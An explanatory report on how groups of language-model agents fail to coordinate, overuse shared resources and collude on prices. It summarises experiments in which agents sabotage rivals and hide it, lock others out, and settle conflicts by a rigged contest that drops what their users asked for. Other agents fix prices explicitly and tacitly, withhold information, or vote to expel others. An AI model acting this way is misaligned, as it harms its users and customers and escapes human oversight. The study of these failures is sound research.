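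Inventing a coordination rule on the spot is difficult. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players try to choose the same lever out of five, but each sees the levers numbered in a different order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reasoned that if both players keep switching to the lever they saw the other choose, they will swap places forever, so one must switch and the other must stay. Its rule was to start with lever 1, switch to the other player's lever if it had a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay. If two copies use this rule and start on different levers, each sees the other on a lever numbered above 1, so both switch and they swap places. Each then sees the other on the lever it sees as number 1, so both stay and they never meet. The rule fails because it depends on a shared numbering, which the players don't have.

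Anthropic saw such collisions in the experiments it published in August 2026. In an early trial, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a shared program at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, a swarm of agents had instructions to work together and each build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used their message channel to divide up the ideas but didn't, and those with similar projects later hit similar failures.

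Shared blind spots are more serious than duplicate branch names, which are easy to fix. Two independent reviewers who each miss one bug in ten will both miss about one in a hundred. If the reviewers are copies of the same agent, they might miss the same one in ten, so the second would add almost nothing.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic then gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed which teams to form, and the last made one agent the chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were inscrutable.

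The five Claude models failed in different ways, however. The researchers counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) the agents merged, and measured code sharing, which is high when an agent works mostly on files that others largely wrote.

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often produced conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. Their merge rate fell steeply as the swarms grew.
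- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they proposed, largely because they hardly worked together. The typical agent kept to its own files.
- Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its changes while also doing a relatively large amount of work on shared files.

Opus 4.8 would have looked like a good collaborator if judged only by the merge rate. Agents often have good reason to keep out of one another's way, but when they do, they have little chance to notice that their separate parts don't make a playable game.

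### Facts that stay private and reports that are false

Agents that have plenty of time to talk can still fail if they don't share what only they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ana, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Every agent therefore sees three points for Ana and one for Ben, although together they know four for Ben.

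Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and have used it to study human groups since Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that groups talk much more about what everybody knows than about what only one member knows. They are also less likely to choose correctly than groups in which everyone has all the facts. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people tend to share the facts that favour the option they already prefer. In the example, all four start by preferring Ana, so nobody is keen to mention Ben's one merit.

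Anthropic put groups of four agents through 400 such episodes per model, with choices about hiring, investments and property. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from a single coin toss. But a single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. The models could evidently weigh the facts, so the groups must have failed either to bring them up or to give them enough weight in the discussion. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison between groups and a fully informed agent to separate bad reasoning from bad interaction.

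Agents also need to recognize when not to trust each other. In another Anthropic test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see, relying on partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the agent that this could happen. The agent could catch the liar only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

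An agent does well on the hidden-profile test by listening to a lone voice and on the scout test by doubting one. Anthropic warns that making a model generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently learn to tell an informed dissenter from a liar. Because the scouts followed a script, the scout test measured one agent's judgement, not how a real group would deal with a liar among its members.

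### When more agents help

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of failure in the logs of working teams. They closely analysed 150 logs from popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted the problems into 14 types, which fall under three headings:

- System design: the people who set up the team gave it unsuitable roles or instructions, or the agents didn't follow them.
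- Inter-agent misalignment: the agents worked at cross purposes, for instance because one withheld information or ignored what another had said.
- Task verification: the team stopped too early or didn't check its result properly.

Despite its name, the middle category doesn't mean that any agent had bad aims. Expert annotators applied the scheme with high agreement, and the researchers then used a language model to label a larger set of more than 1,600 logs. Cemri and colleagues argue that better team design can prevent some of these failures without changing the model. But *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the mix of failures may well differ in newer ones.

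Adding agents can also make a task harder. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same total computing budget for teams and single agents. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%, because its members could look into different sources in parallel. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents scored 57%, and teams whose members didn't communicate scored 17%. Crafting a wall takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

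Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance. They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of wasted work based on the agents' logs. When they counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

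The equal budget matters too, because it gives each team member less computing than an agent working alone. In practice, people often form a team so they can use more computing. Anthropic had a team of 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The team found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 finds in common, though, so using both would have found far more than the separate agents did alone. This task suits a team because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work.

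### Misalignment or lack of skill?

A sceptic could say that these failures have little to do with alignment, because the agents had the right goal and were bad at achieving it together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that are "failing incompetently" from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals at the group's expense.

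Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, make the distinction precise by measuring how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, how well each agent pursues its preferences, how similar the agents' preferences are, and how well the agents work together. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The two hunters who feed one household and both settle for hare fall short only in working together, which Sourbut and colleagues classify as a capability. Each hunter wants what the household wants, has the same preferences as the other, and does the best it can given the other's choice.

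In these terms the sceptic is right, although the skill is missing from the pair rather than from either hunter. Whether the group is misaligned depends on the standard. If the standard is the owner's goal, the hunters fail it, and so does a swarm that doesn't produce the playable game its owner asked for. If the standard is the welfare of everyone affected, miscoordination counts as misalignment when it harms someone, such as a patient in a blocked ambulance. A bad game or a poor hiring decision usually doesn't violate a behaviour specification or the law. Someone who reserves "misaligned" for bad aims may reject the label even when the group fails to achieve the owner's goal.

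The sceptic's more important claim is that the problem will disappear as models improve, and Hammond and colleagues expect roughly the same. Mythos 5's lead on hidden profiles supports this. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from individual alignment. That conclusion seems too strong for the hidden-profile results, where Anthropic's most capable model closed most of the gap. It fits the game experiment better, since Mythos Preview avoided shared work that Sonnet 5 could handle. Size also didn't predict success among the smaller models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested.

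Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a coordination failure in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers pursue shared goals. One agent proposed a scavenger hunt for humans. The others praised the idea and expanded it, and within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the previous one, but the project grew too large and failed. Kozobarich expects larger models to be better at individual work, but not necessarily at working together.

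Making one agent more skilful can't give a group everything it needs. A better driving model might recognise sooner that the car in front follows another country's rule. But once an ambulance is behind them, the two cars need a convention that somebody settled beforehand.

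## Agents that serve different people: conflict and overuse of shared resources

Agents that act for different people often have conflicting goals, even when nobody has given them bad instructions. Each agent may do exactly what its principal wants, and all the principals may end up worse off than if their agents had been less devoted to them.

### Two loyal agents

Suppose two research groups share one computer, and each has an agent that books time on it. Each agent can book only the time its group needs or book extra in case something goes wrong. The numbers are the groups' payoffs, with agent A's group first.

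| | B books what it needs | B books extra |
|---|---|---|
| A books what it needs | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A books extra | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the two shopping agents before the storm, each agent does better by taking more, whatever the other does. If A books extra, its group gets 5 instead of 3 when B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 when B also books extra. So both agents book extra, and each group gets 1 when it could have had 3.

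This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher tried out a game with these features in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners, who can each stay silent ("cooperate") or confess ("defect"). Only the order of the payoffs matters. The best outcome for a player is defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

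In this game, making the agents more faithful can leave both groups worse off. Suppose each agent independently holds back by mistake a tenth of the time. Each group then has a 1% chance of getting 3, a 9% chance of 5, a 9% chance of 0 and an 81% chance of 1, for an average of 1.29. That average rises as both agents hold back more often, reaching 3 when they always do. Developers who tested each agent alone would presumably find the fault and fix it, and once both agents were fixed, each group would get only 1.

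Talking helps less here than when agents share a goal, because A does best by promising to hold back and then booking extra, even if A is certain B will keep its word.

### Two roads and the price of anarchy

Many shared resources have thousands of users, none of whom makes much difference alone. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a town. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets congested, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Suppose every driver has a navigation agent that looks for the fastest route.

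The narrow road never takes longer than an hour, so every agent chooses it. Then x is 1, and everybody spends an hour in traffic. If only a share x of the drivers used the narrow road, the average time would be:

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

The average travel time is lowest when x is ½. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half take an hour, so the average is ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy here is the average travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, which is 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3.

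The even split leaves no driver worse off, but those on the wide road gain nothing. If the drivers took turns on the wide road, everyone would average 45 minutes per trip, 15 minutes less than when they follow their agents' faithful advice.

According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2001 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any road network where each road's delay is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that the limit rises to 5/2 when each traveller is big enough to affect congestion on its own, as a large delivery fleet might be.

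These fairly reassuring limits depend on delays growing linearly with traffic. Computer systems often run well until they are nearly full, then slow down sharply. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x. The agents still all choose it and spend an hour in traffic. The best split now sends about 79% of them down the narrow road and cuts the average trip to about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is roughly 3.5.

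### Five agents and a lake

Overfishing today leaves fewer fish for tomorrow, unlike traffic on Pigou's road, which leaves the road as good as it was. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, the first large test of whether language models can share a resource that renews itself.

Each run has five agents, all based on the same model. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents decide privately how much to catch, see what the others caught, and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends. When the lake is full and each agent catches 10 tons, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so the agents can catch that much every month indefinitely. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. The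 researchers tried to word the instructions to encourage neither cooperation nor greed.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times per version, and counted how often the resource lasted the full twelve months. It did in 8 of GPT-4o's runs (53%), 7 of Claude 3 Opus's, 6 of GPT-4 Turbo's, 3 of Qwen-110B's and 1 of GPT-4's. The eight other models in the main comparison never made the resource last that long, and most of them had used it up after the first month.

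An agent gets about 20 tons if its group empties the lake at once, but 120 tons over the year if the group fishes sustainably. Even a completely selfish agent would want the lake to last, so greed can't fully explain overfishing. The weaker models apparently didn't foresee the effects of their catches. When the researchers asked each model to choose a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on these questions also kept the resource going for longer.

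When the researchers removed discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

The researchers also tried universalisation, or asking "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues connect this with moral reasoning, and they may be right. But the sentence also contained the sustainable limit, which many of the agents couldn't work out, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning.

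In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everybody else's welfare. In some runs the others persuaded it to take less, but the survival rate still fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to 35 units. The newcomer harmed the whole group by faithfully serving a selfish principal.

### Do newer models share better?

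Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on a harder version of the fishery. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but none of the most capable models of 2026. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. At first, the lake can supply 50 units a round, and the five agents need 35 in total. When the supply stayed at that level, the fishery lasted all twelve rounds in 29 of 40 runs, and in 21 of them no agent starved.

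When the lake's capacity shrank during the run, the fishery lasted in only 8 of 40 runs, and at least one agent starved in all but 2. The early surplus would have been just enough to keep all five agents alive if they had saved it. The rules differ too much from GovSim's to compare the percentages directly, but these models had clearly not solved the problem.

In a still harsher setting, fishing alone could no longer feed all five agents. Rehm let some groups vote on their own laws, including laws that removed members. An agent often wrote a general rule and then learned from a trial run whom it would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when the rule would remove another agent, and 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency. This is perhaps the purest conflict of interest in any of these fisheries, because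 better foresight would not have aligned the members' interests.

A public goods game reverses the fishery, since agents decide how much to put in rather than how much to take out. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round, for 15 rounds. An agent could keep its tokens or put some into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its N members, so an agent that contributed c tokens ended up with:

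(20 − c) + 1.6 × (all contributions) ÷ N

With seven members, each token an agent contributes earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to that agent. In each round, agents can also choose a pool whose members can reward or punish one another, with a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Including that allowance, each agent gets 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if no one contributes anything.

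Surprisingly, the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed least. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave 5.4. It gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, whereas none of the four ordinary models ever gave so little. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

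Reasoning does not necessarily make a model selfish. OpenAI's o3-mini gave more at higher reasoning settings, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting had only one run. Later evidence also casts doubt on the split between the two kinds of model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas that the agents played only once. Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time, with its reasoning switched on or off, and so did the other recent models. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. On average, groups got only 7% of the possible gain from cooperating.

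The instructions explain part of the difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so they measured how each model behaves by default. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, which in a one-off dilemma means defecting. GPT-4o was the only agent they tested that regularly cooperated, which made it the least aligned with its instructions. When the researchers changed the game, such as by letting agents sign binding contracts, most of the others cooperated much more.

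*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies larger groups. In one of its examples, many people's assistants use the same online service, which slows down for everyone when too many of them make heavy demands on it. The assistants can't identify or talk to one another, and they act too fast for their users to approve each request, so a user can only choose a general policy. The researchers therefore asked three models to write strategies, some for a user who cares about the group and some for a selfish user, and to turn them into short programs that played 20 rounds.

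They then simulated 512 users who could see how well other users' assistants did and tended to copy the successful ones. The table gives the group's total welfare after many generations of copying, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

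In groups of 64, selfish instructions had taken over in all three games. One reason, in the public goods game, is that an agent that gives up one unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. When groups are small, a few also happen to consist entirely of considerate agents, and these do so well that others copy them. The simulation assumes that users notice one another's results and can easily switch, so it is better evidence about which instructions users are pushed toward than about how quickly they will adopt them.

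### A flooded queue and a turf war

In the experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and soon they ran programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent plausibly improved its own chances by sending requests more often, especially once the others had started. This congestion looks much more like the road with the x¹⁰ delay than like Pigou's original road.

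Anthropic attributes the flood partly to the same similarity that led 18 agents to choose one branch name. Similarity also did harm when Anthropic's agents played a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. Repetition normally gives agents a reason to cooperate. With the payoffs in the booking example, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 at once, but loses 2 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating in return. Defecting is therefore most tempting when few rounds remain. Anthropic's agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all defected at the same moment, and their rewards collapsed. With the booking payoffs, defecting together earns each agent 1 for that round, rather than the 5 it would get by defecting alone.

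The third experiment grew out of something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three agents, all running on the same model, had four hours to rewrite the same piece of server software. Each was told to use a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Only one version could run in the end, so every agent kept finding its work undone. The agents quickly decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, and some disguised what they were doing.

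Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one gave up.
- Truce: everybody agreed to stop or found some other settlement.
- Unsettled: the fight was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many truces, the agents explained their conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked for a human to decide.

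Mythos 5 was less gentle than the 98% figure suggests, because in some of its episodes one agent locked the others out before undoing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic observes that more capable models can use force faster and aren't always more inclined to cooperate.

### Isn't sabotage just individual misalignment?

One objection is that Anthropic's turf war was a case of three misaligned agents in one place, not a problem specific to groups. An agent that wrecks its colleagues' work and hides the evidence has behaved badly by almost any standard.

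This is largely right. The case against composition requires agents that each behave acceptably, and the agents that fought hardest in the turf war didn't. Anthropic's two suggested explanations for the successful truces also concern single agents, namely whether a model thinks about what others are trying to do and whether it knows when to stop and ask a human. The turf war therefore gives little support to Anthropic's conclusion that individual alignment doesn't produce coordination.

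But testing the agent alone would probably not have revealed its misconduct, because without rivals it would have rewritten the software and looked diligent. Even if every agent had behaved perfectly, the three could not all have carried out their instructions.

### What decent agents would still get wrong

Suppose every agent were decent in the everyday sense that it didn't deceive, sabotage or break rules, and helped others when its principal lost nothing by it. The violence in the turf war would disappear. So would the failures that Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, which studied a setting with no dilemma. Ten agents had to complete tasks with pieces of information that other agents held. They lost nothing by sending information, and all had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Groups of OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17%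 of the tasks they could have done, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when a program answered every request, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. It reached 15% when a program made every request and the agents only had to answer. The agents weren't sending the information they had, although withholding it gained them nothing. A model that followed its instructions would fix this.

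Everyday decency does not help Pigou's drivers, however, because nobody thinks it wrong for a navigation agent to recommend the faster road. It also does little to help the two research groups, unless the computer has a rule against booking extra. Sending the job queue 30 requests a second is arguably inconsiderate, but a thousand agents that each sent one request a minute could also overload a small enough system without any of them doing anything wrong.

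A more demanding kind of decency would have each agent care as much about everyone else as about the people it serves. A booking agent like this would compare the totals in the table, which are 6 when both agents hold back, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, and it would hold back whatever the other did. A navigation agent like this would count everybody's delay. One more car on the narrow road spends x hours there and also delays the other drivers by x hours in total, so the agent would choose the wide road whenever 2x was more than 1. Agents that did this would reach the best split on their own. In Parfit's terms, both cases are slopes, where better motives do fix the problem.

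But such an agent no longer serves its principal first. A driver whose agent picks the wide road spends an hour in traffic while the neighbour takes 30 minutes, and might well switch to a different agent. The simulated users in the study by Willis and colleagues switched in much the same way, and in large groups the considerate instructions mostly disappeared. Somebody would have to give the driver a reason to accept the slower road, such as a toll on the other one or a guarantee that everyone takes turns.

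Agents that try to benefit the group can also do it badly. When Willis and colleagues formed groups of 64 using only Gemini's group-minded strategies, the groups achieved only about half of the possible welfare from a shared resource. In the disaster-prevention game, only half the members needed to contribute, but groups of mostly group-minded agents contributed more than necessary, which wasted effort and let others free-ride. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and agreeing on who would contribute might have prevented the excess contributions.

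Decent agents in the turf war would stop early and report that their instructions conflict. Their users would then have to choose a programming language, which seems the right way to settle it. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see whose version ran best. The agent working in Rust thought about which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gracefully gave way. The fighting had ended, but the agents had made a deal among themselves that led two of the three to drop what their users had asked for.

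## Cooperation that harms outsiders: price collusion

When agents settle a conflict among themselves, the deal may harm people who took no part in it. In Anthropic's turf war, those people were two of the agents' own users. When agents sell to the public, their cooperation can harm customers, even if the agents coordinate smoothly, serve their principals well and avoid every failure described in the previous two sections.

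### Two umbrella shops

Suppose two online shops sell identical umbrellas, which cost them €10 each. Every week, each shop's agent sets a price. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. When the lowest price is p euros, people buy 200 − 10p umbrellas a week. Economists call this a Bertrand market, in which sellers compete by setting prices.

If both shops charge €15, either agent can win all the customers by charging €14.99. The other can answer with €14.98, and so on down to about €10, where another cut would lose money. This is the competitive price and the Nash equilibrium for a single week. Someone who owned both shops would instead charge €15, the price that maximises their joint profit, (p − 10)(200 − 10p).

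| Per week | Both charge €10 | Both charge €15 |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas sold | 100 | 50 |
| Shops' joint profit | €0 | €250 |
| Buyers' gain | €500 | €125 |
| Total | €500 | €375 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the umbrellas are worth to them and what they pay. Moving from €10 to €15 is a Pareto improvement for the two shops, but it leaves everyone together €125 worse off, because 50 people who would have paid more than €10 no longer buy an umbrella.

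### How patient the sellers must be

An agreement between two agents to charge €15 lasts only if neither undercuts the other by charging, say, €14.99. Suppose each agent charges €15 until the other undercuts it, then charges €10 forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. An agent that cheats earns about €250 in one week and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps to €15 earns €125 every week.

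How these compare depends on the agent's patience, written δ, which is the value today of a euro earned next week. If δ is 0.9, next week's euro counts as 90 cents. Keeping to €15 is then worth:

125 + 125δ + 125δ² + … = 125 ÷ (1 − δ)

This is at least 250 when δ is ½ or more. With n shops, each earns 250 ÷ n by keeping to the price but can still get nearly 250 by cheating, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three shops need a δ of at least 0.67, and eight need 0.875.

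Most businesses are far more patient than that from one week to the next. Software that changes prices every hour makes the condition even easier to meet, since a cheater profits for only an hour before the others respond. But the condition shows only that a high price can last. Charging €10 forever is also an equilibrium, so the sellers still need a way to get from €10 to the high price.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and parallel prices

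The simplest way to collude is through an explicit agreement, in which the shops' agents exchange messages and settle on €15. Agents might even hide such messages in text that would look ordinary to a human overseer.

In tacit collusion, the agents exchange no messages, but each keeps its price at €15 because it expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Parallel pricing means only that prices match or move together, for whatever reason. If the wholesale price rises to €12 and both shops start charging €12, their prices are parallel and perfectly competitive.

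Competition law generally requires an agreement before it punishes anyone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, write that authorities have been fairly lenient about tacit collusion because people find it extremely hard to achieve and because it is difficult to devise a remedy. A court can hardly order a shopkeeper to ignore competitors' prices the way it can order two managers to stop meeting. Punishing sellers just for having parallel prices would be worse still, because it would catch sellers who had competed properly.

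Economists use the word "collusion" differently. Calvano and colleagues reserve it for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, and exclude high prices that arise because sellers fail to find the best strategy. Others apply it to any price above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the term because of its legal connotations.

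### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs could learn tacit collusion with no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table estimating the profit from each action in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The program usually chose the price with the highest entry, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the entry based on the result.

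Their products differed slightly, so a seller with a higher price still kept some customers. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.92. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the highest joint profit, two programs typically reached 85%. Three reached 64%, and four reached 56%.

To find out why neither program cut its price, the researchers forced one to do so for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. With very short-sighted programs, whose patience was set to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could explain much of that remaining gain. These checks matter because later researchers showed that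 programs can also end up with high prices because they haven't explored enough alternatives.

With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to learn, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Critics could reasonably doubt that any shop would wait that long.

### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training period, because it has already learned a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told that their competitor was also a machine.

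Fish and colleagues told each agent that its top priority was to maximise its user's long-run profit. They added one of two endings to this instruction. In one version, they repeated the point about profit and told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times.

With the second ending, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and the joint-profit price. With the first ending, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above 1.92, and the sellers earned close to the highest possible joint profit. The reminder didn't tell the agents anything new, since when the researchers asked agents with either ending whether a lower price would typically sell more, all agreed. The wording apparently changed what the agents paid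 attention to.

Agents with the first ending also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the recorded runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small but statistically significant, and they support the idea that the agents kept prices up partly to avoid retaliation.

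In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first ending. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the possible extra profit. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, though it seems to have done so less effectively than GPT-4.

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that they all paid the same wholesale price and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

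Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first plainly is, but the second is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or how many times it ran the game. The two umbrella shops' prices would also match exactly if both charged €10.

### When high prices don't last

Several experiments from 2026 show how much the result depends on which agents are selling. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and varied one thing at a time. They set an agent's patience by instructing it how far ahead to maximise profit.

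| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

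Most of these results fit the theory of collusion. Short-sighted sellers are quicker to cheat, sellers with poor data can't reliably detect cheating, and larger groups find it harder to keep colluding. However, three sellers reached higher prices than two, though they took longer to settle. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger set the price and the smaller followed.

How patiently agents act seems to depend on the wording of their instructions. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.68, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Telling an agent to care only about the near future is a much stronger instruction.

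Keppo and colleagues suggest that diversity among sellers may protect buyers, but Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found less reason for optimism. Four sellers, all running on cheap models with little or no reasoning, competed for 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the possible extra profit, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite earned 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model earned 24%. Copies of GPT-5 nano earned none because their prices drifted so high that they drove buyers away.

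On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with only one model. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of Gemini and its partners would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest price and led the others to raise theirs. Gemini then earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less and took its customers. An authority that fined only the seller that raised the price would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

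How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues studied sellers of identical goods, as in the umbrella example. Agents that saw rivals' past prices and posted a new price every round could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and could revise their pricing every 25 rounds drifted toward the competitive price.

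### Bad agents or a bad combination?

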